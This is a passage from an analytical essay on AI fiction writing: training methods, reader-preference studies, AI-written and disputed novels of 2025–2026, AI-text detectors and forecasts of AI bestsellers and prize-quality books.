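Written criteria may also improve a model's writing only up to a point, as the economist Tyler Cowen suggested to Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), recorded that October. When Cowen asked how good GPT-6 would be at poetry, Altman wouldn't say whether it would be GPT-6 or GPT-7, but expected a model to produce something like "a real poet's okay poem". Sun quotes this as a sign of modest expectations. But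 when Cowen doubted that AI would ever write a poem that deserved 10 out of 10, Altman replied, without giving a date, "I think we will reach the 10, and you won't care." He meant that readers care about a person having written the poem.

Cowen worried that the best poems have something no set of criteria captures, so training on criteria might even be counterproductive. Altman answered that it might be enough if people can recognize a 10-out-of-10 poem, even if they can't write one. This answer works better for poems than for novels, because a good reader can judge a sonnet in a few minutes and a company could collect thousands of such judgements in a week.

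The Common Reader's *How long until AI writes a great poem?* objects that a poem's reputation depends not only on critics and ordinary readers but also on whether later poets draw on it, and no company can wait for that. This objection matters less for the milestone of a prize-quality novel, since juries award prizes without waiting to see how a book influences later writers.

### Learning from finished novels

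Developers can avoid scores altogether by training a model to imitate good books. Ordinary training on novels teaches it to continue a page, but not to get from a short request to a whole book. Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*, try to supply the missing steps. They work for a company called Pageshift Entertainment, and their dataset, LongPage, contains about 6,000 public-domain books from Project Gutenberg. They prepared each book by working backwards from the finished text:

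1. A language model divides each chapter into scenes. It scores every scene from 0 to 100 on seven qualities, including action, dialogue and pacing, and summarizes it in short bullet points.
2. The model combines the scene summaries into a summary of the chapter, and records which characters appear and what the prose is like.
3. It compresses the chapters into a plan of the whole book, with the story arcs, the characters' roles, the rules of the fictional world and the style.
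4. It then writes a request that might have led to this book. Some requests are short and informal, others long and detailed.

Training reverses the order, so the model learns to start from the request and produce the plan of the book, then the first chapter, then a plan and the text for each later chapter. The chapter text it learns to produce is always the human author's.

The dataset has 649 million tokens, of which 60% are book text and 39% are plans. By the usual rule of thumb for converting tokens to words, the books average about 48,000 words, just below the minimum for a full-length novel. Zierstek and colleagues trained Ministral 3 14B, a small model by current standards. They chose the version that hadn't been trained as an assistant because that training teaches models to be honest and explain things, while novelists withhold information and write characters who lie.

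They tested the model on 360 new requests, a third of them for fan fiction, and compared its first chapters with those of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They used language models to extract information from each chapter, then applied fixed rules to determine whether it passed seven tests based on theories of narrative. The small model beat GPT-5.5 on all seven and Opus 4.8 on four. Opus did better at keeping a character's goal active, making the opening situation clear and controlling the point of view. The small model had one of its largest leads on leaving a mystery open at the end of the chapter, which it did 32.2% of the time, compared with less than 8% for each of the others. Assistants are weak at this, as the student complained in the essay.

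But a first chapter passes this test even if the book never solves the mystery. A model that had lost track of its plan could also leave questions open, and this model does lose track. The first chapter scored 73% for following its chapter plan, the second 65% and the last one tested 51%, where 100% is full agreement. Very long outputs eventually became repetitive and never recovered. Zierstek and colleagues say that the model doesn't follow its plans well enough for reliable book-length writing. Their results suggest that imitation can improve the opening of a book but hasn't solved the problem of keeping the plot coherent. The scaffolds that Wan and Chen tested have almost the opposite strengths.

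LongPage is close to the kind of data the student asked for in the essay, but its plans were reconstructed from finished books. A real author's notes would include endings she rejected and chapters she moved. The reconstructed plans leave out these changes, so a model can learn from them how a good plan becomes a novel, but not how to notice that a plan is failing.

### Readers compare a page at a time

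Imitation works much better over a single page. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared AI models with 28 writers from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing. Both wrote passages of up to 450 words, each in the style of one of 50 award-winning authors, such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. Their instructions included 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what the new passage should contain.

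Readers then saw one human and one AI passage, without labels, and picked which was better written or which was closer to the author's style. The readers were the same 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated people recruited online. Together they made 10,920 judgements.

In 150 of the pairs, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote from the instructions alone. For the other 90, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They worked backward from finished text, much as LongPage did, but on a smaller scale. They cut the books into passages of 250 to 650 words, had GPT-4o describe what happens in each one, and trained the model to write the passage from the description.

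The table gives the share of pairs in which readers chose the AI passage. The study reports the fine-tuned figures directly, and the others follow from its odds ratios.

| Readers | Instructions only, style | Instructions only, quality | Fine-tuned, style | Fine-tuned, quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | 29% | 27% | 74% | 58% |
| General readers | 51% | 57% | 80% | 70% |

The trained writers strongly preferred human prose before the AI was fine-tuned, but modestly preferred the AI's prose afterward. Fine-tuning didn't change GPT-4o's size or architecture, so neither can explain why these readers disliked its ordinary prose. The improvement also didn't require a reward signal for fiction. The median cost per author was $81, which included generating enough raw text for a novel. An AI detector recognized 97% of the passages written from instructions alone but only 3% of the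 fine-tuned ones, partly because fine-tuning had removed clichés.

The human writers were a weaker comparison than they may seem, because they were imitating someone else for $75 a passage and might do better in their own voices. The results for the fine-tuned models also depend on only 30 AI passages, one per author, which total at most 13,500 words.

General readers hardly agreed with one another. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored between 0.08 and 0.26, while the trained writers scored between 0.41 and 0.67. A company that collected quick ratings from the general public would therefore need many readers for each passage to average out individual tastes. It would also be training its model to suit the public's taste rather than that of experts.

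Lay readers and experts also differ in other comparisons. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) reports that lay readers preferred AI texts in some studies, while two earlier studies with literary experts found that AI fell short of professional writers. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a New York Times quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages, and 54% preferred the AI ones. On this evidence, AI might please enough readers to sell a book long before it could impress a prize jury.

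All this evidence comes from short passages. Chakrabarty and colleagues defend the length by arguing that a passage isolates the voice and quality a writer has to keep up throughout a longer work. That is reasonable for prose, and a model that fails on one page will probably fail over 300. But success on a passage is weaker evidence about a book, since a reader may enjoy a mannerism once and be sick of it by chapter ten. The researchers said that models couldn't yet balance coherence and plot development over thousands of words, though they thought it was only a matter of time before models could.

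The experiment provides almost no evidence about plot, because the instructions specified what the passage should contain. Even if the models had invented the events, a reader could not judge them from a single page. For example, the page on which Ines puts her brother's letter in a drawer could be identical in both versions of the lighthouse story, so a reader could tell whether it was well written but not whether the letter matters later.

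## What the AI-written novels of 2025 and 2026 show

Judging whether a plot works takes a whole book, and people have now published a great many books that AI wrote at least in part. These don't prove that AI can already write a novel, because the books with the best-documented origins aren't the ones that sold well or impressed judges. A few people have explained in detail how they got a machine to write a novel, but often nobody else has published an opinion of the result. The successful books have thousands of readers, but outsiders can't tell how much of the work a machine did.

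### Novels from a short request

David Corn, a journalist at Mother Jones, ran the experiment that comes closest to the strict standard for authorship. In 2026 he gave Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, seven sentences about a struggling writer with five rejected novels. The writer uses a chatbot to write his next novel, sells it without disclosing this, and has a bestseller. After the truth comes out, he writes a second bestseller about the scandal.

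Claude's first attempt had fifteen chapters but only 6,000 words. Corn asked for a full-length version, and several minutes later he had *The Ghost in the Machine*, which by Claude's count ran to about 48,000 words in 41 chapters. That is about 2,000 words short of a full-length novel, but he decided it was long enough for his purposes.

Corn thought the novel "isn't so bad". Libero.it's *Hanno fatto scrivere un romanzo a un’intelligenza artificiale* summarizes his criticisms. The plot has twists and some tension, though its course is predictable. The scene in which the hero confesses to a data journalist impressed Corn enough that he wanted more of it. But the book reads like a draft, with compressed action, little dialogue, thin minor characters and far too many similes. The chapters average only about 1,170 words, which leaves little room for scenes to develop.

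Some of the plot would pass the deletion test. A publisher rejects the fifth novel by Ethan, the hero, for lacking urgency and emotional detail, and a teacher once told him something similar. So when he finally opens a chatbot, he asks it what would make his new story feel urgent, and the answer gives him his book. Without the rejection, he would have no reason to ask. Claude invented these links, but Corn had already supplied the main turning points and the ending, where Forster thought most novelists fail. The experiment is decent evidence that Claude can fill in a simple plot, but much weaker evidence that it can invent one.

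The three detective novels in the *Precinct 99* series started from less. In *I Let AI Write Three Complete Novels While I Slept* (2026), the Substack writer aicentral describes producing them for about $20 each. Another company's model, Grok, generated a list of clichés about mismatched police partners, then the characters, the setting and an outline. After that, a program wrote the first book by repeating these steps for each chapter:

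1. Take the next item in the outline and the last 2,000 words of the story.
2. Expand the item into a more detailed plan of the scene.
3. Draft the chapter with Claude Sonnet 4.6.
4. Have the model criticize the draft and rewrite it.

aicentral's account contradicts its claim that the only human decision was to ask for a "buddy cop mystery with humor". Some borrowed prompts muddled the point of view in the early chapters, and aicentral had AI rewrite them. Claude then read each finished manuscript, listed its continuity errors and plot holes, and regenerated the affected chapters, which aicentral says improved the plots significantly. The second book's outline was too similar to the first's, so Claude rather than Grok outlined the third.

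Most of this help was quality control, and a program could do much of it. The request to find errors was a single prompt that could run automatically at the end of every book, and it was Claude that noticed the repeated outline. So *Precinct 99* probably involved less human plotting than *The Ghost in the Machine*. But aicentral doesn't report the books' length or any reader's opinion of them, and asked for clichéd prose to preserve an example of typical AI style. The repeated outline is also a bad sign, because a coherent plot is less of an achievement if the program produces the same one every time. GPT-4o-mini's 11,800 nearly identical stories have the same problem.

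Coding agents have made such experiments easier because they can work through their own instructions and files for hours. A contributor to the blog Times and Seasons turned to one of these agents, Claude Code, for a horror novel because the length of a single answer had limited the contributor's earlier AI stories to 5,000 to 7,000 words.

In early 2026, a columnist for the Japanese technology site ASCII.jp used the same tool to continue a fantasy serial about Sato, a software engineer reborn in a world where magic runs on badly written code. The columnist had produced the first twelve chapters with Google's Gemini, keeping character notes and a synopsis in separate files and repeatedly telling the model what to correct. Claude Opus 4.6 then read this material and wrote chapter thirteen, in which Sato sets out to find seven keys.

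The columnist felt that Claude's writing matched the best that people can do. That is the highest praise in any of these experiments, but it comes from the person who ran the experiment and is mainly about the prose. The columnist's corrections also shaped the earlier plot. A hunt for seven keys suits a serial because it can go on for a long time without an ending, so the chapter is better evidence about continuing an existing story than about finishing a novel.

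### Books on sale

Two studies have tried to measure how many AI-written books are on sale. In *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) ran 1,000-word previews of about 48,000 Amazon ebooks through Pangram Labs' AI-text detector. It found AI text in almost none of the books released before 2023. The monthly share of new releases with AI text rose to 30% during 2023, 45% during 2024 and over 60% during 2025.

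Over the same period, the number of new English-language ebooks rose from about 100,000 a month to more than 300,000, which provides a rough check on the detector. If people had kept writing 100,000 a month and AI had written the rest, AI's share of 300,000 would be 67%. But these figures cover all ebooks, and some of the fastest growth was in non-fiction such as travel guides.

Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence for fiction in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*. They checked the full text of 14,419 works of genre fiction, nearly all self-published, released between January 2023 and March 2026. In 20% of them, the detector attributed more than a quarter of the text to AI. None of the books disclosed whether they contained AI-generated text.

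These AI-heavy books made up 12.1% of the sales. On average, each sold about half as many copies as a book with no detected AI text. Their share of sales grew from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% by the spring of 2026, when they also accounted for 31% of new entries in the researchers' own top-25 rankings. The most successful one sold 80,431 copies for $643,000.

So some books that contain a lot of AI text do find buyers. Whether AI has reached the milestone of a book with readers depends on how much people helped, which the sales study can't show. A novelist could have plotted and mostly written a book that scores just over the 25% line. Even a score of 100% describes only the wording, because a person could devise the whole plot and have a model write every sentence. In *The Ghost in the Machine*, by contrast, Ethan takes ideas and structure from a chatbot but writes the prose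 himself, so a detector might well classify his book as human-written.

Sales also don't show that readers liked the plot, since people buy a book before they read it and the sales data don't include how many buyers finished. Reimers and Waldfogel found that, across all kinds of ebooks, AI books averaged 4.22 stars and human books 4.46. They estimated that an AI book would collect 61% fewer ratings in six years than a human book from the same category and month.

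Much of the gap is due to who uses AI. When Reimers and Waldfogel compared books by the same author, only a little over a third of it remained. The overall gap also narrowed between 2023 and 2025. But the increase in new books didn't improve the 200 most popular releases in each category each month, and the growth was in books of modest popularity.

Chakrabarty and colleagues looked for rare phrases that appear in no more than five volumes on Google Books and nowhere in a huge sample of the internet. Among top-selling books, the AI-heavy ones contained more of these phrases than books with no AI text, and those that earned more contained more of them. This makes the bestsellers look less original and is a reason not to treat revenue as a measure of how original a model's writing can be, though it doesn't prove that borrowing caused the sales.

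### Coral Hart's 371 titles

Coral Hart, the pseudonym of a South African romance writer, is unusually open about using AI. In The Straits Times' *370 books in 20 months*, she says she has published 371 titles since February 2025. She defines the concept, style, characters and chapter outlines for each one. Her system drafts the book, edits its structure, and checks for dropped plot threads, unfinished arcs and characters whose eye colour has changed. A human proofreader then removes signs of AI and does some rewriting.

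By the strict standard, the plots are Hart's. She says that asking a chatbot for a book without this preparation produces "a flaming dumpster fire of trash", a much harsher verdict than Corn's on a novel he got in almost that way. Her standards may be higher, because she had worked in publishing for 14 years and needs books that romance readers will pay for. Her account also shows how quickly the tools have improved. She needed two or three prompts for each paragraph when she started, and her system can now draft a whole book in one run.

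She estimates that she has sold over a million books, but iAfrica's *South African Author Says She Has Published 370 AI-Assisted Novels* notes that nobody has independently verified this. Earlier in 2026, the New York Times reported more than 200 novels and about 50,000 copies sold. For both sets of figures to be right, her average sales per title would have had to rise from about 250 copies to about 2,700.

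Some of the books may also be short. According to the Russian article *Писательница из ЮАР создала 370 книг за 20 месяцев с помощью ИИ*, Hart's company sells customers finished books of up to 50,000 words for $260, so the longest of these would only just count as full-length novels.

### Three disputed novels

Three other novels of 2026 impressed publishers or prize juries before accusations of AI use brought them down. All three authors deny that AI wrote their books.

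In March, Hachette cancelled *Shy Girl*, a horror novel by Mia Ballard, after people online accused her of using AI to write parts of it. Northeastern University's *Book publishing's AI panic is here* reports that she denied this and blamed an acquaintance who had edited the book. According to Mind Matters, she said she couldn't give more details about the AI editing because she was pursuing legal action. Chakrabarty and colleagues mention an independent analysis that found the book to be largely AI-generated. Even if the analysis is right, a model may have invented the story or only rewritten the sentences of a human draft.

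Jerry Falade, a Nigerian doctoral student in Dallas, lost a larger deal. La Nación's *Por sospechas de uso de IA, se cae un contrato millonario* reports that fourteen publishers bid for his crime novel *Call Me, I'll Hide the Body*, and Minotaur, part of Macmillan, bought it for $2 million. When an editor raised concerns about some passages, his agents questioned him, found him credible and decided not to use a detector. They withdrew the book at the end of July because they could no longer verify how he had written it, and said his account had changed in some respects.

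Falade has published extracts and emails from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and blames racial prejudice. He says that three Black authors had major deals cancelled or interrupted in 2026 after similar suspicions. SmarterArticles' *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026) points out that nobody established that a machine wrote his book, although he couldn't prove to his agents' satisfaction that it wasn't machine-written.

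The third novel came closest to a major prize. *C'était ça ou mourir* ("It Was That or Die"), by the Haitian-Canadian writer Thélyson Orélien, is about a young teacher who flees the gangs in Haiti. It had won four smaller prizes and was on the first list for the Goncourt, France's best-known literary award. On 25 September, the Académie Goncourt removed it from the list. *Plagiat, IA* (Bouhadjera, 2026) reports that the academy cited plagiarism in Orélien's earlier writing, along with analyses suggesting that AI had very probably produced most of the novel. Two days earlier, the academy's president had said he liked the book very much and had never suspected AI while reading it.

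Orélien said he had used AI only for historical research. In October his Quebec publisher, Boréal, dropped him after an outside analysis found traces of AI tags in the metadata of some documents connected with the novel. Chauvin (2026), in *Affaire Thélyson Orélien*, describes the finding as formal confirmation that he used AI in the book. Lautier, in *IA dans un roman du Goncourt*, considers the tags much stronger evidence than a detector's score because they come from the files themselves. Tags in some of the documents make some use of AI more likely, but they can't show how much of the text a model wrote or who devised the plot.

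### What a detector can establish

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared several detectors and found that Pangram's detector was almost perfectly accurate on long and medium-length texts. That is accurate enough for market studies, because a few mistakes among thousands of books barely change the totals, but it may not be enough to judge whether a particular author used AI.

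Suppose a detector catches every AI-written novel but also flags one human novel in 200. If half the books in a market are AI-written, 99.5% of the flagged books are AI-written. But if only one in 50 of the novels that reach a prize jury is AI-written, the figure falls to about 80%, so about one flagged author in five would be innocent.

ActuaLitté's *Thélyson Orélien exclu du Goncourt* argues that if the academy relies on a detector, it should also test the other 15 novels on its list. That would be fairer, but if people had written all 16, the detector would wrongly flag at least one of them about 8% of the time. The academy's decision wasn't unanimous, and the novelist Pascal Bruckner was among those who opposed it. UA.News' *Falade loses $2m deal over unverified manuscript provenance* quotes the chair of the Caine Prize, an award for African writing, as saying that detectors, including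 Pangram, are not infallible.

Writers accused of using AI have started to defend themselves with records of their work. Kathryn O'Connor Mertens denied using AI for her novel *Wild Horse Country* and said she had drafts, handwritten notes and research to prove it, according to The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book*.

Detectors can also miss AI text. In the experiment on imitating award-winning authors, one detector flagged only 3% of the passages from fine-tuned models. The AI novels people know about are therefore mostly those with the usual habits of AI prose. If someone fine-tuned a model on good fiction and quietly published an excellent novel, it might not appear in the market studies or the scandals, though this doesn't show that such a book exists.

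### Why acceptance and withdrawal prove little

Acceptance by editors and juries is evidence that a book is good, because they are experienced readers who have money or a reputation at stake and judge more than an isolated page. If a model wrote most of Orélien's novel from a short premise, AI has come close to prize quality. But outsiders don't know how much a model wrote, and there is no evidence about the premise. If Falade wrote his own book, the fourteen bids show only that he is a good novelist.

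The withdrawals don't show that the books were bad, either. None of these publishers or juries said that a plot was incoherent. Falade's agents still called his text outstanding when they withdrew it. The Académie Goncourt said its role was to honour literature written by women and men, a rule that would exclude an AI-written novel however good it was.

Publishers also have a commercial reason to be careful. As SmarterArticles explains, American copyright law doesn't protect machine-generated material without enough human authorship, so Minotaur could have paid $2 million for a text anyone was free to copy.

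Minor use of AI in a novel has no bearing on whether AI can write one. Life.ru's *370 романов и шестизначный доход* reports that Philippe Jaenada, who won the Goncourt in November 2026, later said he had consulted ChatGPT three times for his novel. He had hidden a sentence from ChatGPT in the book and invited readers to find it.

The table separates what is reasonably well supported from what would follow if the disputed or unverified claims were true.

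| Work | Human help | What the evidence supports | If the claims or accusations are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Ghost in the Machine* | Seven-sentence synopsis and a request for more length, as Corn reports | Nearly novel-length text with a plot that satisfied one reader | The same |
| *Precinct 99* | Genre, error checks and a new outlining model, by aicentral's own account | Three complete books of unknown length | Coherent plots with little human help |
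| Japanese serial | Repeated corrections to the first 12 chapters, by the columnist's own account | A continuation of an existing story | Excellent prose in a plot that a person helped to shape |
| Coral Hart's romances | Concepts, characters, chapter outlines and proofreading, by her own account | Books with readers, but human plots | Over a million sales, but still human plots |
| AI-heavy bestsellers on Amazon | Unknown | Books with buyers | The same, since nobody has made a specific claim about authorship |
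| *Shy Girl* and *Call Me, I'll Hide the Body* | Disputed | Nothing about AI | AI text good enough for major publishers |
| *C'était ça ou mourir* | Disputed | Some use of AI, of unknown extent | AI text close to prize quality |

### Complaints about the books

Many critics think AI-written books fail as novels. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy says many are so badly written that they are called "slop", and quotes an Amazon reviewer who was angry that the company hadn't warned customers. People who make these books are also often unimpressed. aicentral admits that the prose in *Precinct 99* is repetitive, and Hart says her first drafts aren't good.

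Earlier systems had more basic problems. In *Can You Vibe-Code a Novel?*, Yudhanjaya recalls testing Google's LaMDA with other writers. He says it wrote like an amateur who relied on clichés, and became incoherent once its context window was full, which happened within a very short story. Corn found a 48,000-word text predictable, rushed and overwritten, but thought the plot held together.

That looks like real progress on coherence, though the comparison is between two people's impressions of very different tasks. The general complaints about slop are even less informative about plots, because they are mostly about the prose, and a reader who gives up after ten pages doesn't find out whether the ending works.

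## Dated forecasts, surveys and bets, and how they have fared

Most people who have put a date on machine-written fiction have asked about bestsellers or prize-quality books rather than plots. They chose bestsellers because anyone can check a list without reading the books. Only one dated forecast, from a panel of experts in 2025, mentions plot holes.

### Who asked what

The longest series of forecasts comes from surveys of AI researchers that Katja Grace, of the research project AI Impacts, ran in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest, which had 2,778 respondents. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar survey from 2019.

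In Grace's surveys, researchers predicted when AI would be able to write a "novel or short story good enough to make it" onto the New York Times list. The task counted as feasible once one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. A short story would therefore be enough, even if nobody published it.

Users of Metaculus, a website that collects and scores predictions, have forecast the real event. *When will the first AI-generated book be on the New York Times* (2022) collects their predictions of its date, and *Will a book written by a language model make the NY Times* (2020) collects their estimates of the chance that it happens before 2030.

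Two other forecasts concern AI writing of prize-winning quality. In December 2024, Gary Marcus, a scientist and well-known sceptic of generative AI, made a public bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage's *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, including writing books good enough for a Pulitzer. A week later, users of the forecasting site Metaculus were predicting the winner in *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, put three scenarios for 2030 to its panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers.

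| Forecast | Date | Event | People | Result | Milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher survey | 2016 | "Novel or short story good enough to make it" onto the New York Times list | 352 in the whole survey | 2046, 2049 or 2059, depending on the method | A book with readers |
| Researcher survey | Autumn 2019 | A New York Times bestselling novel | 296 in the whole survey | 2034 | A book with readers |
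| Researcher survey | Summer 2022 | Same wording as 2016 | 738 in the whole survey | 2032 or about 2038, depending on the method | A book with readers |
| Researcher survey | Autumn 2023 | Same wording as 2016 | About 250 for this task | About 2030 | A book with readers |
| Metaculus | 4 July 2025 | "First AI-generated book" on the list | 98 | 17 March 2029; middle half from November 2026 to March 2034 | A book with readers |
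| Metaculus | 23 October 2025 | The same | 99 | 25 October 2029 | A book with readers |
| Metaculus | 14 November 2025 | "Book written by a language model" on the list before 2030 | 268 | 60%; middle half from 45% to 75% | A book with readers |
| Marcus and Brundage | 30 December 2024 | "Pulitzer-caliber books, fiction and non-fiction" by the end of 2027, as one of ten tasks | 2 | Odds of 10 to 1 on at least eight of the ten | Prize quality |
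| Metaculus | 6 January 2025 | Winner of that bet | 54 | Marcus 83%, Brundage 17% | Prize quality, in part |
| Murphy and colleagues | From June 2025 | "What percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario at the end of 2030 | 339 on the panel | Slow 28%, moderate 49%, rapid 23% | From a coherent plot to prize quality |

### One survey, three dates

The answers researchers gave in a 2016 survey have been combined in different ways, producing three dates for a 50% chance of an AI-written bestseller. The original paper gives 2049, Zhang and colleagues give 2059, and Alexander gives 2046 in *Through a Glass Darkly*, an essay that grades these surveys.

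For each task, a respondent gave three points, for example the years by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Alexander used the median of the dates people gave for a 50% chance. Grace and colleagues instead fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, showing the probability that the task would be feasible by any given year, and then averaged all the curves. Zhang and colleagues also fitted curves, each defined by two numbers, its shape and its scale. They then drew a single curve from the median shape and the median scale, because there is some evidence that this gives more accurate forecasts and is less sensitive to outliers.

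How forecasts are combined can matter a lot when people disagree. If five researchers' 50% dates are 5, 8, 10, 40 and 100 years away, the median is 10 years. But the probabilities they give for it happening within ten years might be 80%, 60%, 50%, 10% and 2%. These average about 40%, so the averaged curve reaches 50% some years later.

Zhang and colleagues reanalysed the 2016 answers about human-level AI with their own method, which moved the date only slightly, from 2061 to 2058. They presumably did the same for the bestseller, which would explain why their date differs from the original by ten years. A change that large suggests that the 2016 answers don't support any precise date for the bestseller.

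The 2022 survey has the same problem. Alexander gives 2032, while The Decoder's *A survey of 2778 researchers shows how fragmented the AI science community* gives about 2038, a date apparently read from a chart of the averaged curves. Only dates from the same method can show whether opinion changed, so each column below should be read separately.

| Survey | Median answer | Averaged curves | Median shape and scale |
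|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2046 | 2049 | 2059 |
| 2019 | | | 2034 |
| 2022 | 2032 | About 2038 | |
| 2023 | | About 2030 | |

The date moved earlier in every column. The gap between 2034 in the 2019 survey and 2038 in the 2022 survey could come entirely from the method, so it doesn't show that researchers had become more pessimistic.

The largest shift came between 2016 and 2019, when the forecast date moved 25 years closer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that transformer-based advances in language processing may have been the reason. OpenAI had announced GPT-2 only months before the 2019 survey.

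This optimism about fiction was unusual. By Alexander's figures, researchers moved their forecasts later for 27 of the survey's 32 tasks between 2016 and 2022. Their forecast for folding laundry, for example, moved from about 2021 to 2027. The bestseller was one of only five tasks they expected sooner than before.

The next shift followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. If The Decoder read the chart correctly, the forecast date for an AI-written bestseller moved eight years closer between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, while the date for the average task moved one year closer. The 2023 survey also included researchers from more conferences and journals, but that doesn't explain the change. In the later journal version of the paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compared respondents from the original two conferences with the rest, and the two groups' dates for the bestseller differed by only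 about five months.

### How the researchers did on other tasks

None of the bestseller dates has arrived, so the best available check is how the same surveys did on tasks that AI has since achieved. Alexander and two other judges reviewed the list of tasks in 2023. The 2016 respondents did well. Of the milestones that could be graded, they predicted six too early and six too late, and they correctly picked 2023 for a good high-school history essay.

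The 2022 respondents did much worse. AI had done nine of the tasks by the time Alexander graded the forecasts, all earlier than predicted. ChatGPT did five of these about three months after the survey closed, although the respondents had expected them to take four to ten years. They also gave future dates for some tasks that AI had already done, such as playing poker at championship level.

This comparison is a little unfair to the 2022 respondents. The earliest date they gave for any task was 2024, so anything that happened by 2023 was bound to count as early. Still, eight of the nine tasks happened when the respondents had thought the chance was below 10%. If those estimates had been sound, no more than about three of the 32 tasks should have happened that early. Five of the surprises came from a single product, so they are closer to one large mistake than five separate mistakes.

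Given this record, researchers may have been too cautious about the bestseller as well. But they were bad at predicting which tasks would come first. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the expected and actual order. The task they expected soonest in 2022 was beating the best human players at Angry Birds, which AI still couldn't do when Alexander wrote.

A similar reversal may be happening with novels and mathematics. Researchers in the 2023 survey expected AI to solve a famous unsolved mathematical problem by 2050, about two decades after it wrote a New York Times bestseller. OpenAI's models have since reportedly begun to answer long-standing questions in mathematics, though these may not be famous enough to meet the survey's definition. Nobody has yet shown that a model wrote a New York Times bestseller. Even if the researchers' forecasts for AI in general were too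 slow, it doesn't follow that their forecast for novels was too.

### What the Metaculus forecasters expect

Forecasters on Metaculus can change their predictions at any time, so their forecasts respond to news faster than surveys do. In July 2025, their median date for the first AI-generated bestseller was 17 March 2029. By late October, it was 25 October 2029. The median had moved 222 days later in 111 days, so the expected wait grew. Only one forecaster joined in that time, so most of the change probably came from existing forecasters revising their estimates.

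A median date of late October 2029 implies a slightly more than 50% chance of a bestseller before 2030. Forecasts on the separate yes-or-no question were 52% at one reading and 60% at another. Different groups answered the two questions, so the gap between 60% and the implied chance isn't surprising.

The July forecast gave a one-in-four chance of an AI-generated bestseller by 27 November 2026. Seven weeks before that date, none of the machine-written novels with a well-documented origin has appeared on the list. If the date passes without one, that will be consistent with the forecast, which gave that outcome a 75% chance. The forecasters also gave a one-in-four chance that the first such book will come after March 2034, including a 2.4% chance that it will come after 2099.

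They also expect AI bestsellers to remain rare for a long time. In October 2025 they gave a 25% chance that by 2050 AI would be the main author of at least a quarter of the novels that reach number one on the list.

Metaculus has a reasonable record, though a weaker one on AI. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions, 56 of them about AI. The forecasts beat a simple statistical rule by a score of 0.88 on the AI questions and 1.25 overall. The lower score may only mean that the AI questions were harder.

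### What a place on the list measures

A bestseller list ranks books by sales, and a good plot is only one reason people buy a book. J. K. Rowling's detective novel *The Cuckoo's Calling*, published under a pseudonym in 2013, sold modestly until a newspaper revealed that she had written it, and it became a bestseller within days.

An AI-written novel could therefore become a bestseller before AI can construct a good plot, for example if a celebrity put her name on it. The Metaculus questions cover any "book", so a memoir or diet guide with no plot might count. Readers might also be curious enough to buy the first novel that a large publisher openly advertises as machine-written, though this would probably work only once.

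Commercial obstacles could also keep AI novels off the bestseller list long after AI can write a good one. After the scandals of 2026, publishers have good reasons to avoid a book they know or suspect a machine wrote. Without a publisher's marketing and distribution, even an excellent novel could easily miss the list.

The Metaculus question is also hard to settle because writers may not disclose that they used AI. None of the AI-heavy novels in the Amazon sales study did. If a novelist had secretly used a model to write a New York Times bestseller, the event would already have happened but nobody could settle the question, so the Metaculus date is a forecast of when people will find out.

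The researcher surveys avoid some of this because respondents only had to judge whether a text would be good enough for the list. But the list includes clumsy books and leaves out excellent ones, so it sets no minimum standard of quality. Two researchers could agree about what AI will be able to write in 2030 and still give different answers, because one may be thinking of a formulaic thriller and the other of a widely admired literary novel.

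### Ten tasks and $22,000

Brundage wins the bet if AI can do at least eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027. Four are things an ordinary adult could do, such as following the plot of a new film. Two need professional skill. The other four are at the limit of what people can do, and include writing books worthy of a Pulitzer, writing screenplays worthy of an Oscar and making discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, all "with little or no human involvement".

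If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. If he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. At those stakes, Brundage breaks even if his chance of winning is 20,000 / 22,000, or about 91%. According to an update to the announcement, the odds reflect Brundage's strong confidence, not a lack of confidence on Marcus's part. But both men promised to donate their own stakes whoever wins, so the result only changes who picks the charity. The 91% figure is therefore weaker evidence of what Brundage believes than it would be if he had to pay only when he lost.

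A panel of judges acceptable to both men will decide the result and can take months to do so. They will decide whether AI could produce a prize-winning book at a modest cost, even if nobody has published one. The announcement suggests this might mean $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. Ten person-weeks is a lot of human effort by the strict standard for authorship, and it would matter a great deal whether people spent that time building software or improving the plot.

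In early January 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave Brundage a 17% chance of winning his bet. That figure is for the whole bet, not for a Pulitzer-quality novel alone. Brundage can miss two tasks, so he could win without the books as long as AI managed either the screenplays or the discoveries. He could also lose if AI wrote the books but failed at three other tasks. The books task is stricter than the prize-quality milestone, since it covers non-fiction as well as fiction.

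The forecasters were much more confident on a related question, giving a 99% chance that before 2030 AI would be able to read a novel and reliably answer questions about it.

### A share of votes, not a probability

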